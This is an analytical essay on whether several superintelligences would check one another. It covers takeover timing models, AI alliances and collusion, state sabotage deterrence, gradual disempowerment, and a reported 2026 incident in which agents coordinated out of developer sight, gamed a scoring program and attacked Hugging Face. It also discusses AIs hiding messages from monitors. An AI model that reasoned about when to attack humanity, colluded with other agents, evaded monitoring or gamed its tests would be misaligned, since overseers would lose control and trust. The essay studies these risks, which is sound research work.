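The AI gets stronger as it waits, but the number of competitors also grows. In the table, which uses invented growth rates for illustration, the AI starts with no competitors and a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity.

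| Years waited | Overall chance if its chance against humanity doubles yearly and rivals grow by half | Overall chance if its chance against humanity grows by half yearly and rivals double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 2.6% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, the AI should wait until it is certain to defeat humanity, between the sixth and seventh years, and then attack immediately. In the right-hand column, waiting only makes its prospects worse, so it should attack at once, even with a 99 percent chance of failure. titotal concludes that a slow takeover would come with many warnings, because weak AIs would make desperate attacks, sabotage their successors and inform on one another.

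AIs could improve their chances by working together against people, but titotal doubts that such an alliance would last. In his example, two AIs get a payoff of 50 each if both wait and 20 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. Each AI does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 20 instead of 50.

The argument assumes that AIs will accept nothing less than complete control, which titotal doesn't necessarily believe. AIs with more modest goals could divide up resources and might have little reason to fight. He also acknowledges that rivals may appear slowly if a powerful AI needs a huge and expensive facility. An early AI could slow them further by sabotaging other developers, or by staging a disaster that made people afraid to build more. The first AI's best option would be to disable its rivals before they were ready, the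 case Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model.

### Can gradual progress still give one side a decisive lead?

Slow progress doesn't guarantee that rivals keep up. A footnote by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quotes an example from Bostrom in which the leading project is six months ahead of the next. Each project's AI takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the second project reaches the self-improvement stage. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

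The simple Lag-Attack-Defense model implies that the shape of the takeoff doesn't matter, because a finished defense holds against any attacker, however capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call it an open question whether the outcome should instead depend on the two systems' relative capabilities. Bostrom's view seems more realistic, because a defense built by a roughly human-level system would probably not stop a strong superintelligence for long.

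Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has also argued that even gradual progress can produce a decisive advantage. This is plausible partly because a short lead is worth more when technology is changing quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers it likely that a century of technological progress will take only a decade if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the ordinary rate, and a seven-week lead, the recent median for public models, would be worth about 16 months.

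Whether that is enough depends on the rival. A five-year lead in hacking tools might be decisive against another company, but it might not be against a country with nuclear weapons, since such countries have long deterred opponents whose conventional forces were more than five years ahead of theirs.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that fear a rival's superintelligence can act before it exists, without having one of their own. The best-known plan based on this idea comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that they predict great powers will fear for their survival if a rival tries to build superintelligence on its own, and will use force to stop it. These powers might launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centers, or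 even bomb its computing and energy infrastructure. A government that expected such attacks would have little reason to start building superintelligence.

Sabotage makes the length of the takeoff important again, because outsiders can intervene during it. Suppose a government needs 40 days to notice a rival's project and 20 more to disable it. If the rival's AI needs 100 days to take off and attack, the government can disable it in time, but if the AI needs only 50, the government is too late. So the threat of sabotage works best against slow projects, although the fast ones are the most frightening.

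The plan may be most vulnerable to detection. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a government couldn't hide a superintelligence project, because rivals could monitor its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. Rivals could probably detect a large project this way, but they would learn much less about how close it is to success. If AI systems were rapidly improving their own software on the same chips, the data center might look the same from outside.

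*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count planes or missiles. Even a fairly good detector would produce many false alarms if real emergencies were rare. Suppose a government investigates 1,000 suspicious developments, of which 20 are real emergencies. If it recognizes 90 percent of the real ones and mistakes 5 percent of the others for real, it gets 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If it attacked after every alarm, nearly three in four of its targets would be harmless.

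A government could also make the opposite mistake. Its policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to intervene, and a rival that expected this wouldn't believe a threat to intervene. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders in a crisis would have to make quick decisions using floods of AI-generated data, and that secret cyberattacks might already have weakened one side without it knowing. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

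Even a government that judged the danger correctly might not be able to remove it. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either bombing the other over what looks like ordinary research. They add that a government might still accept the risk of nuclear war if it saw an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States accepted that risk in the Cuban missile crisis.

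Katzke and Futerman take the danger of an attack more seriously. They think a government might gamble that it could destroy enough data centers to remove its rival's lead without starting a wider war. Cyberattacks and conventional weapons could make this more tempting, because they seem less likely to provoke full nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly came into direct military conflict with the leading country, though a game is weak evidence of how real governments would behave.

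The government that is ahead might also be tempted to attack. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves, as well as to deny them to a rival.

If spies can steal the leader's AI, rivals can easily stay close behind. Better security could prevent this, but it would give rivals more reason to attack. Concentrating the work in one well-guarded place would also make it easier to destroy with a single strike.

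### The Manhattan Trap

Some advocates of an American project to build superintelligence compare it to the Manhattan Project. They argue that the United States must win the race because whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes a race self-defeating.

They argue that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast. If they grew gradually, rivals would see they were losing and could respond with spying or force. The technology would also spread across borders, so a country could stay competitive without being first. But people are also most likely to lose control when growth is very fast. Methods that worked on one system might fail on another that was orders of magnitude more capable, and researchers would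 have little time to find new ones. A race makes this worse by moving money and people from safety work to making the system stronger.

Losing control would also be more harmful in this case, because a system that could defeat every other country's military could presumably defeat its own country's too. Katzke and Futerman claim only that the risk is higher if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage than if it doesn't. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

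The argument is persuasive against anyone who expects both a sudden leap and an easily controlled system, but less so if a moderate lead can be decisive. In Bostrom's example, the leader has a year to study its system as it improves. That is a short time but not a hopeless one, and rivals may not understand what is happening soon enough to intervene. A superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrents. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could preserve these deterrents even against a superintelligence. If he is right, even a very fast leap might not give the leader a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, and the main reason for racing would disappear.

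Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race between the United States and China: a country could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the AI it was racing to build. They quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how accepting such a risk could be rational for a single country. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, it will go ahead.

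If inspections convinced American officials that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5 percent, by the same reasoning they should stop. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

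That figure depends heavily on how attractive it is to win alone. If a country racing alone got 9.5 instead of 2, the other side would have to be at least 67 percent likely to hold back for restraint to be the better choice. If it got more than 10, each side would race whatever the other did, just as the AIs in titotal's example attack to gain one extra point. Leaders who believe they could control a superintelligence will put this payoff much higher than leaders who don't, so the two governments may disagree about whether racing is the better choice regardless of what the other side does.

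Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence and worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They recommend that governments share safety research even with rivals, since no country benefits when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

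## Would several superintelligences keep people safe by checking one another?

Several superintelligences might share the world if none disables the rest. Each would be far more capable than people, so people's safety would depend on whether the systems restrained one another and whether they had any reason to include people in their arrangements.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support their tentative preference for such a world with a thought experiment in which each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will share human values. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition of systems that don't share their values, as small countries often do in international politics.

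### How many allies do people need?

In the thought experiment, each system has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, so the chance that at least one of ten is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Ten copies of one design are either all aligned or all misaligned, so the chance stays at 10 percent.

But one aligned system out of ten may not be able to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say people may survive if a "critical mass" of systems is aligned, but they don't say how many that is. The table shows how much that number matters.

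| Aligned systems that people need | Ten independent systems | Ten copies of one design |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

If people need three allies out of ten, they would be slightly better off with the single gamble. Having more systems makes the share of allies more predictable, which helps if a twentieth of the systems can protect people but hurts if it takes a fifth. Among 100 independent systems, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least 5 are aligned, but only about a 0.2 percent chance that at least 20 are.

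Systems from different companies would probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Their developers use different methods, but Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences. A company might also run millions of copies of one model, but those copies would count as only one gamble.

The allies' power matters as well as their number. In the ratio formula for contests, with m = 2, allies who hold 10 percent of all power have a 50 percent chance against one equally strong rival, but only about a 1 percent chance against all the other systems together. The allies could easily hold a smaller share of the power than their share of the systems. A developer that spends extra months on safety may finish later, and an aligned system would presumably turn down some profitable but harmful work.

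Even strong AI allies might find it harder to protect people than to protect themselves. Goldstein points out that biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on AI systems, so an aligned AI could win a war in which everyone it was protecting died. If a single system can cause a disaster, adding more systems adds danger. If ten systems each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be nearly 10 percent.

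Hostile systems might sometimes protect people for selfish reasons. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, suggests that an AI would interfere with an attempt to exterminate humanity if it thought its rivals would benefit more than it would. This seems right, but the protection disappears if the rivals expect to benefit equally or can agree in advance to share the gains.

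### Would the rivals combine against people?

People who doubt that a balance of power among AI systems would help often point instead to the balance between AIs and people. If the AIs want a different future from the one people want, and are willing to cooperate, the danger depends on their combined strength relative to people's, however evenly they have divided that strength among themselves. A revolt might also come with little warning, because would-be rebels tend to avoid small, hopeless uprisings and act once they expect enough others to join.

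The AIs wouldn't have to like or trust one another to make a deal at people's expense. In 1884 and 1885, representatives of 14 states, several of them bitter rivals, met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African ruler took part. One explanation for such cases is that the powerful can negotiate with one another much more easily than the weak can negotiate with any of them. AI systems could exchange thousands of offers while people were discussing their first one, so if people offered an AI something for its help, a rival AI would have time to offer it more.

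Weaker parties don't always lose this way. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies. It had to give up territory to both empires but stayed independent, partly because each preferred a buffer to a shared border. But a buffer is useful to rivals who still fear each other, and two AIs that could fully settle their differences wouldn't need one.

A small example shows what the choice depends on. Two AIs each control 45 percent of the world's resources and people control 10 percent. A joint attack on people would be easy and would destroy only 2 percent of all resources. If the first AI instead sides with people against the second, they have a 60 percent chance of winning, the war destroys 20 percent, and people keep their 10 if their side wins. (The numbers are invented.)

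| What happens | First AI expects | Second AI expects | People expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the peace | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| The two AIs attack people | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| The first AI and people attack the second AI | 42 | 32 | 6 |

Both AIs do best by attacking people, even though neither cares about the other, but the advantage is small. If people could make the attack destroy 12 percent of all resources instead of 2, each AI would end up with 44 and would prefer peace. If people instead supplied each AI with something worth 5 that it would lose by attacking them, peace would be worth 50 to each, more than the attack. People's safety among several superintelligences may therefore depend at least as much on what people can offer or destroy as on how the AIs feel about one another.

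Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book's main claim is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. If so, building several would only increase the number of systems outside human control. Yudkowsky also expects superintelligences to be so good at making deals with one another that they would appear to act almost like a single agent.

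### Do smarter systems make better bargains?

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay describing projects the Foresight Institute would like to fund, lists three difficulties in cooperating: finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing the deal. It predicts that AI will reduce all three. Enforcement could change the most, because AI programs might be able to read each other's code and check in advance how the other will behave, whereas people can't see each other's thoughts.

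Two copies of the same program could maintain the kind of alliance that titotal expects to collapse because each AI gains a little by attacking alone. Faced with the same choice, the copies will make the same decision, so neither can attack alone, and both do better by waiting. Different programs could reach the same result if each could verify that the other would wait only if its partner also waits.

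Two AIs could build a joint successor that pursues both their goals, weighted by how much power each had. A system with 1 percent of the power might accept a 1 percent weight if the alternative were destruction. People would have trouble joining such an agreement because they would need to check that a superintelligent design gave their interests the promised weight. If they could check that, they could probably have built an aligned system themselves.

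There are also reasons to doubt that such bargains would hold. Today's models consist of billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, so a system could have another's code without understanding it. Even a system that understood the code perfectly would need to know that its partner was running that code and had no hidden copies running something else. Greater intelligence should help a system make these checks, but it should also help its partner evade them.

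Rapid progress creates another problem, because an upgrade to one AI can quickly weaken a rival's threat to fight. In Goldstein's model, a side that wins a war with probability p, when the war destroys a share d of the resources, can expect a share p(1 − d) of the original resources. Suppose two AIs dispute resources that produce 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. This year the second AI has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 40 units a year from fighting. Next year an upgrade to the first AI will cut that chance to 20 percent, and the second AI could then expect only 16 units a year from fighting.

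The first AI can offer the second all 100 units this year, but it can't credibly promise more than 16 units a year after that. Over 11 years, the second AI expects 440 units from fighting now and only 260 from accepting the offer, so it fights. Goldstein makes this argument about conflict between AI systems and people, but it applies equally well to two AIs that improve at different speeds. He also cites Fearon's finding that gradual shifts in power are easier to bargain over than sudden ones.

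Smarter AIs would find it easier to keep bargains if their relative power were stable, and perhaps harder if it kept changing. People could lose either way, because failed bargains can lead to war between AIs, and successful ones can include agreements to get rid of people. Ideally, AIs could rely on each other to keep public agreements but not secret ones.

### Why a conspiracy might fail

Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent secret agreements between AIs. He argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion becomes harder as systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge and situations, and harder still when some are assigned to audit the others. Adding more systems can also help. He says the arguments that advanced AIs will inevitably collude are ill-founded.

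The number of systems matters because one informer can expose a plot. If each system that hears about a plot has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the plot has a 60 percent chance of staying secret among 10 systems, 8 percent among 50 and less than 1 percent among 100. If all 100 are copies that make the same decision, the chance of secrecy is 95 percent. Diversity therefore helps people both by making it more likely that some systems are aligned and by making it harder for the rest to conspire.

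But a careful plotter would approach only the systems it expected to agree, and it could hide its messages in ordinary text, where people and weaker models wouldn't notice them. An informer also needs some reason to think it will gain by informing, and someone to tell who will believe the report and can act on it.

Drexler's argument is about systems that answer questions in a setting people design. People can give these systems separate information, withhold outside resources and compare their answers, so a plotter would have little to offer an accomplice. Superintelligences that run companies, own property and talk freely could offer each other a great deal. The argument is therefore a good reason to think people could safely use several advanced systems for research, such as alignment research, but a weaker reason to expect independent superintelligences to check one another.

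### The attack on Hugging Face

Some evidence now exists about how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves, behave when they unexpectedly find one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR with help from the safety research group Redwood Research, examines the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

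The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They were surprisingly well organized. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others developed signals for vetoing or pausing one another's work, although coordination sometimes broke down and they came into conflict.

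When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90 percent of them soon took part, even though they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Ajeya Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, her personal account of the investigation, that agents did not free ride and often volunteered for work that did not particularly benefit them.

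This seems to be evidence against the idea that large numbers prevent collusion, but the agents weren't diverse. In a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The same developer built both models. The agents also wanted the same thing, and a trick that worked for one would work for all, so they had nothing to divide and little reason to betray one another. Rival superintelligences might have different designs, and any land or computing power that one took would be unavailable to the others.

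The incident is therefore much better evidence about copies and close relatives than about rivals. In a count of allies, the 1,200 agents were closer to one system than to 1,200. That is a serious problem for any developer that plans to have copies of a model monitor one another. The incident also shows that developers can believe they have separated their systems when they haven't.

The investigation covered only a few days of activity. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The volume of material meant they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not study whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern.

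A more relevant test would use models from several developers, give them tasks in which one agent's gain was another's loss, and reward agents for reporting a plot. If nearly all of them still joined the plot, there would be much less reason to hope that rivals would restrain one another.

### People as bystanders

A lasting balance among AIs could still be dangerous for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that even if many of the systems are aligned, a long, indecisive war between AIs could make humanity a "civilian casualty". They think several superintelligences are safer than one only if such conflict is rare enough.

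For several AIs to be safer than one, wars that wipe out humanity would have to be very rare. If a single superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, people have a 90 percent chance of losing everything, but they take that risk only once. If a war among several AIs had a 1 percent chance each year of wiping out humanity, the risk would add up to 63 percent over a century. At about 2.3 percent a year, the risk over a century would be 90 percent, the same as with a single superintelligence.

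Human wars often have limits because both sides have similar things to lose. Each can spare the other's cities in the hope that its own will be spared. Goldstein fears that this won't work between people and AIs, because AIs may have no cities or civilians. The problem could be worse in a war between two AIs, where neither side has civilians of its own and both may see people as irrelevant, or as workers who keep the enemy's power plants running.

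Goldstein uses a game to illustrate the problem. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that its opponent will too. Familiar limits, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, can create that confidence. Two AIs might find limits of their own, such as sparing each other's data centers, but those limits would protect people only by accident.

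### When caring about people is a cost

Competition could also harm people without any fighting. Dan Hendrycks argued in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that natural selection acts on anything, living or not, that varies, passes traits to later generations, and has traits that affect how much it spreads. AI systems differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies and armies will copy whichever ones help them win. Systems that spend resources on human interests would then lose ground to systems that don't.

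Even a small cost can matter if competition goes on long enough. For example, two groups of AIs might start with equal wealth. The first reinvests all its income and grows by 20 percent a year, while the second spends a tenth of its income on people and grows by 18 percent.

| Years | Share of all wealth held by the AIs that spend on people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 30% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 200 | 3% |

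If AI greatly speeds up the economy, this could take far less time than the table suggests. But the second group also gets richer every year, so it has more and more to spend on people. Its shrinking share harms people only if the two groups compete for something that can't keep growing, such as land or energy, or if the richer group uses its advantage to attack. Both seem likely eventually, because no economy can grow by 20 percent a year forever on one planet.

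Selection also depends on the rules of the competition. If every system had to pay a tenth of its income to support people, those that did so willingly would have no disadvantage. The tax would be hard to enforce on systems smarter than the tax collectors. Other AIs might enforce it, since each would want its competitors to pay.

### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI planning to take it. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well today partly because they can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the ability to threaten a strike or otherwise withhold their cooperation.

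For example, if a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's work, a strike by half the workforce costs it 40 percent of its revenue. If people's work supplies only 10 percent, the same strike costs it 5 percent, and the government can ignore it. Some governments funded mainly by oil already depend much less on taxing their citizens.

Each step could look reasonable when people take it. A company replaces its managers because AI makes better decisions, and its competitors have to follow or go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area weaken people's position in others. For instance, people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to pass laws that protect their incomes.

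A balance among AIs offers no protection from this and could make it worse, because competition pressures companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI. The process also doesn't require misaligned AI in the usual sense, since each system might do exactly what its owner asks.

Losing an economic role doesn't always mean losing political power, though. Retired people do little paid work, yet they are among the most influential voters in many democracies. But the workers around them are often their children and expect to retire themselves, which gives them a reason to protect pensions that AI systems would not have. The argument seems strongest as a warning that people would depend on laws they could no longer defend.

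### Could competition preserve human values?

One hopeful reply is that competition created human values. Kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats help groups cooperate, and groups that cooperate tend to beat groups that don't. Competition among AIs might therefore produce similar values, rather than eliminating everything except a drive to expand.

Competition might also preserve variety. Plankton species compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one becomes very common, others gain from adaptations that exploit or resist it. Coalitions can have the same effect among agents that plan, since the others have a reason to unite against any agent that gets too strong.

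People who make this argument accept that cooperation develops only when agents have roughly equal power, gains to share, and repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated. AIs could meet some of these conditions better than people do, because they might have perfect memories and be able to monitor one another's thoughts. But if they became good enough at working together, they might merge into one enormous mind, which would end the balance of power.

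The argument is weakest for people because it depends on equal power, which they would not have. AIs might be honest and even generous with one another while leaving people out, much as humans have treated one another far better than they have treated most other animals. Even if people recognized the AIs' values, those values might not be good for people. Corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but hardly anyone would be content with a world that contained only corporations.

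Another objection is that superintelligences may not need values to cooperate. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. A system that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it could cooperate until that moment and then stop. Such cooperation would protect people only while they were useful.

So competition may well produce a functioning society of AIs, but it gives little reason to expect that society to include people, who would need some other way to gain a place in it.

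### Giving AIs a reason to trade

Goldstein suggests designing institutions that make cooperation with people worthwhile for AIs whatever their goals are. In the earlier example, a trade worth 5 to each AI was enough to make peace better than attack. The hard part is finding something people could still offer in trade.

Basic economics is partly reassuring, because even an AI that is better than people at every job can gain by trading with them. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or do 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one program or do one repair. In the time the AI takes to do a repair, it could write 10 programs, so it would gain by paying a person anything less than that to do the repair. This holds only while the AI's time is scarce. If the land and energy that support the person could run another copy of the AI, the AI would gain much more by taking those resources than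 by trading. Horses and mules were displaced in much this way, and their number in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

People's property might therefore protect them better than their labor would. People own nearly everything now, and AIs that wanted secure property of their own would have some reason to support a legal system that protected everyone's. A weaker AI might defend people's rights to avoid becoming the next target. But the AIs could instead set up a separate legal system that protected only themselves. That would be harder if people and AIs already used the same courts, banks and property records, because breaking the rules that protect people would then disrupt the AIs' own business.

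*Multipolar AI is Underrated* recommends extending existing institutions for voluntary cooperation to AI systems and making computer security much stronger, to stop those systems from simply taking what they want. It also proposes personal AIs that would look for deals and negotiate for their owners. These assistants might let people take part in negotiations that move too fast for them, but a person would need one that was trustworthy and nearly as capable as the superintelligence on the other side.

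Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. Giving AIs physical territory could also provide the shared boundaries that help limit wars. An AI with property and a vote has a peaceful way to pursue its goals and more to lose from a war. He also suggests capping increases in AIs' capabilities, to keep agreements from collapsing as AIs become stronger.

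These rights would also give AIs more power, and denying AIs property was one of the safeguards Grace mentioned. The two approaches conflict, and which is better probably depends on how strong the AIs already are. Weak AIs can't do much about being denied these rights, while very strong ones could take what they wanted if people refused to trade. People would have the best chance of getting good terms before AIs became that strong, but that is also when they would find it hardest to see why they should offer any.

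If each copy of an AI got a vote, an AI in a country of 50 million voters could outvote everyone else by running 51 million copies of itself. A fixed share of seats for AI systems would prevent this, but only as long as the AIs agreed not to change it.
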